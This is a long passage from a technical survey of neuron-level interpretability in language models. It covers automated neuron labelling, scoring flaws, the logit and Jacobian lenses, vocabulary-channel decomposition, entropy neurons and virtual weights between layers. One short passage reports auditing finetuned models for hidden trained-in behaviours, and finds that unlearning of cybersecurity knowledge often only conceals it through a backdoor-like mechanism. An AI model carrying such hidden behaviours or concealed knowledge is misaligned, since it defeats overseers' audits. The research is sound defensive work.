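Both rows average 3. The top of the fraction is 69 and the bottom is √(80 × 72) = 75.9, so the score is 0.91. A score of 1 would mean the two rows rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

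Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked less well on larger models.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent one thing that is hard to put into words. GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would see, since human descriptions were better than its own. Or the simulator may have misapplied a correct description. The 2023 results therefore don't show that only one neuron in 300 is readable.

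### Better descriptions from 2024 onwards

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce showed how much neuron descriptions depend on the tools used to produce them. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for about five cents each. They highlighted the strongly activating tokens instead of printing a number beside every token, generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, and kept the one with the best simulation score. They also trained a small model to simulate neurons.

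The choice among candidate descriptions made a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five samples scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "mentions of stability, reliability" and "specific terms related to technical information". The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. With only one description, this neuron would probably have looked uninterpretable.

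On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and descriptions by an expert, who could revise each one to improve its score, averaged 0.55. OpenAI's average in 2023 was 0.151, but the two studies used different models and text. The simulator also explains some of the difference. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with an ordinary prompted model, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. They warn that a simulator trained on activations may learn associations between descriptions and neurons that people wouldn't recognise, and so give higher scores to descriptions that are less clear to a reader.

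Because Llama's neurons are gated, each one received separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations. The two descriptions were often related. For example, one neuron activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern", and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

Later researchers mainly made labelling more efficient or more thorough. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes methods that need less compute than simulating every activation, and in 2026 the company Goodfire used AI agents to write descriptions.

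### How a wrong description can score well

Top examples show where a neuron is active but not where it is inactive. Suppose a neuron responds to "Monday" and "Tuesday" but to no other day. Its top examples contain only those two words, and an explainer will probably write "days of the week". Scoring won't reveal the error if the passages used are more top examples and a few random passages, which rarely mention the other five days. If all seven days are equally common, the neuron doesn't respond to 71% of the words that fit its label.

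Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's labels for errors of this kind. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates.

They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons carried the concept to the model's output, and found little or no causal effect. This is a weaker objection to the labels, because a neuron can detect a concept correctly while many others detect it too. The small effect of ablating one neuron in the largest Pythia model suggests this kind of redundancy.

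Deliberately looking for exceptions can catch labels that are too broad. In the weekday example, a single sentence about Friday would be enough to do this. OpenAI had GPT-4 invent possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activation on them and let GPT-4 revise its description, which raised the scores.

Weak activations are harder to account for, because the correlation gives them so little weight. For example, a neuron might have activations of 10 on five tokens, 1 on twenty tokens, and 0 on another 75. If a description leads the simulator to predict the five strong activations perfectly and 0 everywhere else, it scores 0.98, although it misses 80% of the tokens on which the neuron is active.

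Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling from every interval and correlating ranks instead of raw values, so that a few very large activations couldn't dominate the result. Choi and colleagues scored mostly top examples, and acknowledge that some behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

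### Four ways for a gated neuron to be active

Labeling a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately can still miss a second meaning. Each activation sign can result from two combinations of signs for the gate and in values, so each label may cover two different situations.

An example is the last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B that Gerstner and Schütze had expected to have mostly positive activations. Its write vector points towards the token "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. They read the strongest examples for each combination of signs:

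| Gate | In | Effect on "again" | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | More likely | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | Less likely | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| − | + | Less likely | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | More likely | Where "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once" |

The case in the last row is the easiest to understand, and it occurs on about 17% of tokens. But its activations never exceed 1.58, while those in the first row reach 3.48. A list of the neuron's top positive activations would contain only first-row examples, so the neuron would look unreadable.

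When the gate value is negative, Swish is so close to zero that the in value has to reach about −5.7 to produce an activation of 1.58, and would have to reach about −12.5 to match 3.48. Methods based on top examples will therefore usually miss activations produced with a negative gate. This one hand-picked neuron doesn't show how often the two routes to a positive activation have different meanings. But Cammarata's audit counted positive and negative poles, and a pole with one clear function at its strongest activations could have another when the gate is negative.

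### Labelling bands of activation

If a neuron means one thing at 2 and another at 8, it may need two labels. NeuronLens, a method from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assigns each concept its own band of activations. For a set of labelled texts, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation on each concept. The concept's band is

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

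If the activations follow a bell curve, this range contains almost 99% of them. In one unit of Llama 3.2 3B, values near the middle of the technology band came from news stories about microprocessors, while values near the top came from stories that mixed technology with business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans.

To test the bands, Haider and colleagues tried to make models fail on one news category without affecting the others. They set the selected units to zero either on all text or only when a unit's value fell inside the target category's band. In Llama, both methods reduced accuracy on the target category by 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when they zeroed whole units and by 48 when they zeroed only the bands. Zeroing only the bands also did much less damage to general prediction, raising perplexity from 7.0 to 8.0, compared with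 12.8 for whole units.

The bands clearly help, but a loss of 48 points on the other categories means they overlap a lot. The formula makes such overlap likely. If two concepts have the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart, 69% of the second concept's activations fall inside the first concept's band. The means would have to be about five standard deviations apart for the bands to be nearly separate.

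NeuronLens also defines a neuron differently, as one coordinate of a layer's output vector (the residual stream after the layer). Each coordinate sums contributions from many components, and such sums tend to form bell curves. An MLP neuron's activations are more often close to zero with a few large values, so a mean and standard deviation may describe them poorly. Using separate labels for separate ranges could still work for MLP neurons, but this experiment doesn't test it.

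### Human tests on image models

The most direct comparisons of neurons with learned features come from image models, because people can judge pictures quickly. In a typical test, described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), a participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives a score of 50% on average, and a higher score means people have recognised a pattern, even if they can't name it.

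*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 481 people on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants recognised shared patterns more reliably for features from SAEs and similar methods than for neurons, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The researchers found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16 only when they compared learned features.

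*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In AlexNet, a 2012 image network, people found the most important components significantly clearer than the most important neurons.

If the principal components are easier to interpret than the neurons, the likely reason is that the network's features point in directions that don't match its neurons. That result is not evidence of superposition, because a layer can't have more principal components than neurons, and the components are orthogonal.

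None of these three networks is a transformer, and Cammarata's retrained Inception network suggests that how clear neurons are can depend heavily on architecture. Colin and colleagues also used the most strongly activating images, so their experiments don't show whether weaker activations fit the same pattern.

In image transformers, even the choice of interpretability measure is uncertain. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation scoring to SAEs trained on such models by having a captioning model describe each image patch. They found that standard measures of SAE interpretability correlated neither with the simulation scores nor with one another, and they call the evidence on the interpretability of SAE features inconclusive.

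The forced-choice test itself would work for language models, with passages in place of pictures. If researchers drew the passages from every activation strength and combination of signs, the test would measure whether people can predict when a neuron is active. Researchers would not first have to agree on what counts as a single concept.

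## Finding out what a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron always adds the same write vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, even if it looks polysemantic because it responds to both recipes and battles. Researchers can examine that vector without running the model on any text.

### Multiplying by the unembedding matrix

The simplest way to interpret a write vector **w** is to treat it as if it were the final residual vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, as Elhage and colleagues did with the base64 neuron. The product

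W_U **w**

contains one number per token, which is the change in that token's logit for each unit of activation. Sorting the tokens by this number shows which ones the neuron promotes and suppresses most.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has five tokens and **w** = (2, −1, 0).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Change in logit per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0, 1) | 4 |
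| dog | (1, −1, 0) | 3 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| tax | (−1, 1, 1) | −3 |
| law | (−1, 2, 0) | −4 |

This neuron promotes words about animals and suppresses words about government. At an activation of 0.5, it raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and lowers that of "law" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "cat" against "law" by about 55. At an activation of −0.5, it does the opposite. Because a gated neuron's activation can be negative, the bottom of the list can matter as much as the top.

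Only differences between logits affect the prediction, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. A neuron that raised every logit by 4 would therefore promote no token. The final normalization also changes the size of the effect, but on any one token it divides all five numbers by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) introduced this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they described an MLP as a memory in which each read vector is a key that matches certain text and each write vector is the value stored under that key. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, they checked whether the token each write vector promoted most was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11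 onwards the match rate climbed to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing.

That test is harsh, since a neuron can usefully promote a word that doesn't come next, or promote several words about equally. A second paper by Geva and other colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), therefore looked at all the top tokens in each list. It found that many write vectors promoted a small set of related tokens. On this account, the model's prediction builds up as thousands of neurons each slightly raise the scores of some set of words.

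### Why the reading is exact only at the end of the model

No later layer processes the output of a neuron in the last layer, so W_U **w** is that neuron's whole effect on the logits, apart from the final normalization. For a neuron in layer 10 of 32, the same product gives only the direct effect, from the output that stays in the residual stream unchanged until the end. It leaves out any effect the neuron has through the next 22 layers.

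An early neuron's direct effect on the output may reveal little about what it does. If the neuron marks the current word as a verb, later layers can use that mark to choose the next word, but the mark may not resemble any token's unembedding vector. The list of tokens the neuron promotes would then look random, even though the neuron has a clear function. This could explain why Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement in the first ten layers.

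The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through a model, has the same problem. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, because it relies on a direction meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces this assumption with a measurement of what later layers do on average. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it in three steps:

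1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a token t. Calculate how much each coordinate of the final residual vector would change if each coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ changed slightly. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Do the same for the effect on every later token in the prompt, since attention can carry the change forward.
3. Average all of these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 prompts.

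The outcome is a single matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

For a neuron that writes to the stream at that layer, the reading becomes W_U J_ℓ **w** instead of W_U **w**. The averaging takes a lot of compute, but researchers only need to do it once per model. After that, each neuron requires a matrix multiplication.

A small case shows what the extra matrix does. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 has the write vector (0, 1, 0), and the vocabulary includes "web", with unembedding vector (0, 1, 0), and "spider", with (0, 0, 1). The direct reading gives "web" 1 and "spider" 0. But a neuron in layer 12 reads the second coordinate. On half of all text it is active, and adds 4 to the third coordinate for every 1 in the second. On the other half it is off. Averaged over both halves, each unit in the second coordinate adds 2 to the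 third, so

J₅ **w** = (0, 1, 2)

The J-lens gives "spider" 2 and "web" 1, reversing the order. This better summarizes what the layer 5 neuron leads to, although 2 is wrong for any actual text because the indirect effect is always either 4 or 0.

Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts because a direction may lead to "spider" on one prompt only through something peculiar to that prompt. The average keeps what the direction tends to make the model say, now or later, across those contexts. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, where visitors can try the tool on open models, has an example that asks Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" ranks first in the readout from the residual stream, although Qwen answers without writing out any intermediate steps.

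A Jacobian also describes only small changes. If the layer 12 neuron needed at least 3 in the second coordinate to become active, its derivative would be zero whenever the stream held less than that. The lens would then record no indirect effect, even if the layer 5 neuron sometimes activated the layer 12 neuron by writing 5 to that coordinate. This approximation is most likely to fail for strongly active neurons, which are also the ones researchers most want to understand.

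Another limit is that the method can only name concepts that have their own token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute part of this noise to token positions whose erratic derivatives corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. They report that the lens brings out intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, but present the result as preliminary. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, describes a family of alternative lenses.

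Researchers can also use the matrix in reverse, to find the vector that best promotes a given token. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) calls this the token's writing vector. In the example, the writing vector for "spider" in layer 5 is (0, 2, 1), so the most efficient way to make the model output "spider" from that layer is to write mainly along the direction for "web".

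### Separating several meanings in one write vector

A list of the tokens a neuron promotes can mix several groups. A reader can separate five weekdays from five makes of car by eye, but real lists are often long and their groups overlap. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that automates the separation using only the model's weights.

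ROTATE relies on the kurtosis of the numbers in W_U **w**. Kurtosis is the same measure of heavy tails that revealed the unusual coordinates of the residual stream. It is high when a vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. For a random vector, the numbers resemble a bell curve. To check the measure, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting one clear concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

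In a toy vocabulary of 100 tokens, "Monday" and "Tuesday" have the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0), "Ford" and "Toyota" have (0, 1, 0), and the other 96 tokens have (0, 0, 1). A neuron with **w** = (1, 1, 0) promotes all four named tokens equally, and the kurtosis of its dot products with the 100 unembedding vectors is about 23. Rotating **w** by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0, 0) makes it promote only the two weekdays, and the kurtosis rises to about 48. Rotating it 45 degrees the other way makes it promote only the two car brands.

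The real method searches for such rotations by gradient descent. It rewards high kurtosis and penalises moving far from the original vector, because the search could otherwise drift to a high-kurtosis direction unrelated to the neuron. After finding a direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, it hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, for 50 searches in all.

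They ran ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and two in Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. This tests the neuron's input side, and for it they had applied ROTATE to the gate vector.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best SAE comparison | Random |
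|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The SAE baseline split the same weight vectors using features learned from the residual stream. ROTATE does better in every layer, though about half of its channels in Gemma still fail. Listing the top tokens, then hiding them and listing the next ones, did no better than chance, so ROTATE's results depend on the rotations.

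Removing a channel from a neuron's weights gives stronger evidence than a matching description. When Avrahamy and colleagues subtracted one channel from a read vector, the neuron responded less to the corresponding text but responded to other text as before. Subtracting one from a write vector had a similarly selective effect on what the neuron promoted. Descriptions of whole neurons assembled from channels also won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on top examples, including those made with Choi and colleagues' method.

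The number of channels doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the procedure runs 50 times on every vector. Even a neuron that promotes only weekdays would yield 50 channels, most of them minor or closely related. The weights alone also don't show which channels matter, because later layers might use only one part of the write vector, even though the neuron adds all of it whenever it is active.

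### One neuron for two people called John

Shone and Dunlap read neurons' write vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which helps the model complete a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have unrelated subjects, but in both cases the neuron adds a push towards the token "John". Choi and colleagues' automatically generated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

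Whenever this neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of **w**. "John", which the neuron promotes, is therefore among the tokens that **w** suppresses, and a researcher who listed only the tokens that **w** promotes would miss it. Suppose the gate value is 3 and the in value is −2, which makes the activation −5.72. If the dot product of **w** with the unembedding vector for "John" is −0.4, the neuron raises that logit by about 2.3, before normalization.

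The apostle and the program share only the name "John", so a list of tokens can't distinguish them. Measured by its output, the neuron has a single function, getting the model to output "John". Judging neurons by their outputs will tend to make them look simpler than judging them by their inputs, because many different situations call for the same word. This isn't necessarily a flaw. Later layers receive only what the neuron writes, so if two situations lead it to write the same thing, its effect is the same in both.

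The harder problem for the 1% figure is that it can miss content that has no word. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens picks up only a small set of the features a model represents, and the grammatical role of a word is probably one of those it misses. A neuron that promoted "John" and also wrote a signal about sentence structure would appear to have one meaning. Switching the neuron off would reveal the second part only if the researchers measured something that depended on it. So the finding is good evidence that neurons seldom mix unrelated concepts that can be named, but weaker evidence about everything else they write.

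The rate is also per case, so if 100,000 neurons contributed to a prediction and the same rate applied to all of them, up to about 1,000 would be adding unrelated concepts. That would be a small minority, but it could still cause problems for someone trying to account for the whole prediction.

The 50 channels that ROTATE extracts from each vector need not contradict such a low rate, because ROTATE searches for every direction that can be made distinct, including weak directions and ones related to each other. A gated neuron may also have one meaning when it adds **w** and another when it adds −**w**, but it cannot add both on the same token.

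### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Earlier studies had suggested that models represent the same concept differently at different depths. If that were generally true, a researcher would need a new dictionary for every layer, and could not use write vectors to compare a neuron in layer 8 with one in layer 20.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether each layer has its own code by taking the vector a neuron writes and adding it at a different layer. If each layer did, the vector should lose its meaning or acquire a new one. It kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons write in what Shone and Dunlap call an approximately fixed basis.

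The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, and the spider example shows why it is still needed despite this. The vector (0, 1, 0) promotes "spider" whether a neuron writes it in layer 5 or layer 10, because the neuron in layer 12 converts it. Its meaning is stable across those layers, but the unembedding matrix alone would not reveal it. If the vector were added at layer 15, after the conversion, it would promote only "web". A model can therefore have one code over most of its depth and a different one near the end, where Gurnee and colleagues find that abstract concepts give way to representations of the words about to appear.

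A shared code also gives some support for describing connections between neurons by their weights. If directions changed their meaning every few layers, we would learn very little from the dot product between one neuron's write vector and a much later neuron's read vector.

### Facts that many neurons recall together

Shone and Dunlap agree with the third objection they examined, that no single neuron holds a fact. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and they formed several paths to the answer, each of which a person could follow.

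Neurons can be individually readable even when many of them share a job. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", whose logit is 6 higher than that of the nearest rival. Twenty neurons each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Some promote French cities, some respond to towers and promote places famous for them, and others promote capitals. Switching off any one of them lowers the lead to 5.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. If the contributions simply add up, a researcher would have to switch off 13 for the rival to win. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though all twenty have an obvious role.

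Redundancy of this kind could also explain why Huang and colleagues saw so little effect when they intervened on labelled neurons. It also means that anyone who wanted the model to forget where the Eiffel Tower is would have to find most of the twenty neurons and change them without damaging their other functions.

### Detectors and steering vectors

If the readings are right, they should help researchers choose neurons for practical tasks. Geva and colleagues tried this in 2022. They increased the activations of a few GPT-2 neurons whose write vectors promoted suitable words, which reduced the toxicity of the model's output by almost half.

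In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons by their top passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readouts. They then used these neurons' activations to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron needs no labels or training, so it may still be the best choice for a kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

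To test whether write vectors could control the model, they added them to the stream as steering vectors, which are directions used to push a model towards some behaviour. These worked about as well as vectors obtained by training. Successful steering shows that adding a write vector has the effect its label predicts, but the neuron may normally have little influence, since researchers can add far more of the vector than the neuron ever does.

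Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into the model and hidden. Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to study "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. In some of these models, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes how a model behaves.

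### Neurons that change confidence without promoting a token

Some important neurons appear to do nothing when researchers multiply their write vectors by the unembedding matrix. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls them entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Their write vectors are unusually long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero.

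Their effect comes from the final normalization, which divides the stream by its overall size. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and B with (0, 1, 0), and the final residual vector is (4, 1, 0). An entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 10), which has a dot product of 0 with both tokens. Under RMSNorm, the prediction still changes:

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
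|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 10) |
| Root mean square | 2.38 | 6.24 |
| Logit of A | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Logit of B | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Probability of A | 78% | 62% |

The neuron makes the model less confident without favouring either token. If it wrote less than usual, the model would become more confident. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons, called entropy neurons, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, these neurons adjusted the model's confidence when it detected and continued a repeated sequence.

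The J-lens has the same blind spot. It measures effects on the final residual vector before the last normalization and then applies the same unembedding matrix, so (0, 0, 10) in the last layer would still give 0 for both tokens. ROTATE looks for directions that stand out in the vocabulary, so its search wouldn't favor this one.

Researchers can detect these neurons by ablating them twice. In the first run, they remove the neuron and let the normalization adjust, which in the example raises the probability of A from 62% to 78%. In the second, they remove the neuron but keep the divisor at 6.24, and the probability stays at 62%. This shows that the neuron's whole effect passes through the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues used this comparison to separate entropy neurons from neurons that act on the logits directly.

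They also found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. Increasing such a neuron's activation can shift the prediction towards common words in general, which is sensible when the next token is hard to predict. The effect is visible through the unembedding matrix, but a list of the twenty tokens these neurons promote most would probably look like an arbitrary selection of common or rare fragments. The pattern appears only when someone plots the effect on every token in the vocabulary against that token's frequency.

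## How neurons in one layer drive neurons in later layers

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron in a much later layer can therefore read that output directly, and the weights alone show how strongly it would respond.

### The direct weight between two neurons

The residual stream is a sum, so a later neuron's dot product with it splits into one term for each thing that an earlier component wrote. If neuron B has read vector **r** and each earlier neuron s has activation a_s and write vector **w**_s, then

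**r** · **x** = **r** · (embedding + attention outputs) + sum over earlier neurons of a_s × (**r** · **w**_s)

The direct weight from neuron s to neuron B is **r** · **w**_s, where **r** is the direction B reads and **w**_s is the direction s writes. For example, if neuron A writes along (0.5, 0, 1) and B reads (1, 0, 1), the direct weight from A to B is 1.5. When A has an activation of 3, it adds 4.5 to B's input, ignoring layer normalization.

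- The direct weight is 1×0.5 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 1.5.
- A adds 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to B's input, before normalization.

If A's write vector were (1, 0, −1), the direct weight would be 0 and A would add nothing to B's input. If the write vector were (−0.5, 0, −1), A would lower B's input by 4.5.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the direct weights between neurons in different layers as "virtual weights" in 2021. The model doesn't store them, but multiplying the later layer's input matrix by the earlier layer's output matrix gives all the virtual weights between the two layers. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and about 623 million of these virtual weights.

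A gated neuron has two read vectors, so it has two direct weights from each earlier neuron. Together these can raise or lower its activation, depending on what else the neuron reads. Suppose neuron A adds 4.5 to the gate value of a later neuron B and −3 to its in value, and B's gate value would otherwise be 0. If B's in value would otherwise be 5, A raises B's activation from 0 to 8.9. If the in value would otherwise be 1, A lowers B's activation from 0 to −8.9. Connections to attention heads are more complicated still. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes three separate routes by which an earlier component can connect to a head.

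### What the sum leaves out

Normalization divides the stream by its overall size before B reads it, so B doesn't receive the full 4.5. If the root mean square of the stream is 9, for example, A's contribution falls to 0.5. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which turns A's write vector into (0, −0.5, 0.5) and lowers the direct weight from 1.5 to 0.5. Subtracting the mean has a large effect here because the example has only three dimensions, but the effect is usually small in a stream with hundreds.

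Neurons in the layers between A and B can react to A as well. Suppose a ReLU neuron M sits between them, reads (0, 0, 1) and writes (−1, 0, 0), and the stream's third coordinate would be 0 without A. Leaving normalization aside:

- A writes 3 × (0.5, 0, 1) = (1.5, 0, 3), so M's activation is 3.
- M writes (−3, 0, 0), which lowers B's input by 3.
- Switching A off would remove both effects, so B's input would fall by 1.5 rather than 4.5.

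If M wrote (−2, 0, 0) instead, it would lower B's input by 6, and switching A off would raise B's input by 1.5. A's direct weight to B is positive in both cases.

Attention adds paths between tokens. A head that copies A's output from an earlier token multiplies it by the head's learned matrix, which can change its direction. If that matrix turned (0.5, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0), A would drive B on the same token but have no effect on B through that head on later tokens. A can also influence which tokens the head attends to, and the direct weight between A and B doesn't include that effect.

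In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to the common description of the stream as linear, such as Elhage and colleagues' statement that it has a "deeply linear structure", and asks what it is linear in. The stream is the sum of what the layers wrote to it. But adding a vector **v** at layer 10 does not simply change the stream at layer 20 by **v**, or by any simple function of **v**, because every layer in between reads a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is linear in the same weak sense, since its current state is the sum of all its layers' outputs with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others.

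Hewitt concludes that the transformer architecture alone does not justify trusting steering vectors or the logit lens. These methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use additive changes, but researchers have to test empirically whether they work in each case.

Despite this objection, the direct weight is still useful for a limited purpose. Once a model has processed some text, the sum shows exactly where B's input came from, but not what that input would have been if A had been inactive. In the example with M, the sum attributes 4.5 to A and −3 to M, although M was active only because of A. Some models also normalize an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and in those models the amount A writes also depends on the other neurons in its layer.

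### Neurons with the potential to communicate

Direct weights are only worth computing if read and write vectors are meaningful directions. Kearney (2023), in the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium by comparing six sets of directions: the MLP read vectors, the MLP write vectors, the singular vectors of each (perpendicular directions that summarise a matrix), the singular vectors of the residual stream, and the stream's own coordinates.

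The concepts were simple linguistic ones, such as whether a word is a plural noun or whether a token has already appeared in the text. For each concept, Kearney took 5,000 tokens that had the property and 5,000 that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. Kearney then searched each set of directions for the one that best separated the two groups of tokens with a single threshold.

The read vectors did best on the vast majority of concepts, though the margin varied widely. After the attention block in layer 5, the best read vector identified repeated tokens 94% of the time and the best write vector 87%, while the other four sets all scored 62%. For tokens that were third from the end of a sentence, the read vectors scored 64% at the same point and the others 61% or 62%.

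This supports the theoretical argument for treating neurons as special, but the comparison slightly favours them. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 read vectors per layer and 1,024 stream coordinates, so the best read vector is picked from four times as many candidates. That could explain a gap of two or three points but is unlikely to explain one of 32.

Kearney then searched GPT-2 Medium and the larger GPT-J for pairs of neurons in which one might pass information to the other. The method compares every write vector with every read vector by cosine. If the cosine is high and the writing neuron is in an earlier layer, it could write something that the other neuron reads.

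Kearney found that in most layers, write vectors aligned best with read vectors in the same layer, even though neurons in that layer have already read from the stream before the write happens. Kearney had expected the alignment to be strongest with the next few layers and to weaken with distance. Many neurons wrote along, or directly against, the direction they read, which suggests that they amplify or erase information already in the stream.

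Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the write vectors in Kearney's plots, which all have a cosine of at least 0.4 with some read vector, are unlikely to be aligned by chance. But a high cosine shows only that B's input would change if A became active and nothing intervened. A might be active only on Korean text and B might matter only in Python comments, so the connection would have no practical effect. The cosine also doesn't account for the lengths of the vectors or how active A gets. A very active neuron can have a large effect through a small weight, so a low cosine doesn't rule out influence.

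### Interference weights

Some strong connections exist only because directions in the stream have to overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and explain them with a toy model of superposition that arranges five features as a pentagon. Each of the five outputs should respond to its own feature and ignore the other four. The correct weight from feature 1 to output 2 is 0, but the actual weight is 0.309, because five directions in two dimensions can't all be orthogonal. Interference weights affect what the model computes, but they do nothing useful and may do harm.

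Researchers can't always remove interference by ignoring small weights, because Olah and colleagues found that useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size in a more elaborate toy model. Comparing two training runs gave a better clue to which weights were useful. When they trained the simpler toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

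Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The transformer has one layer, 1,024 ReLU neurons, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so the direct weights are exact. They considered the neurons too polysemantic to use, so they trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces what an MLP does using a larger set of rarely active features. They then computed the 331 million weights that connect tokens, positions, features and logits.

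In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but it does little harm in practice because other paths through the model outweigh it.

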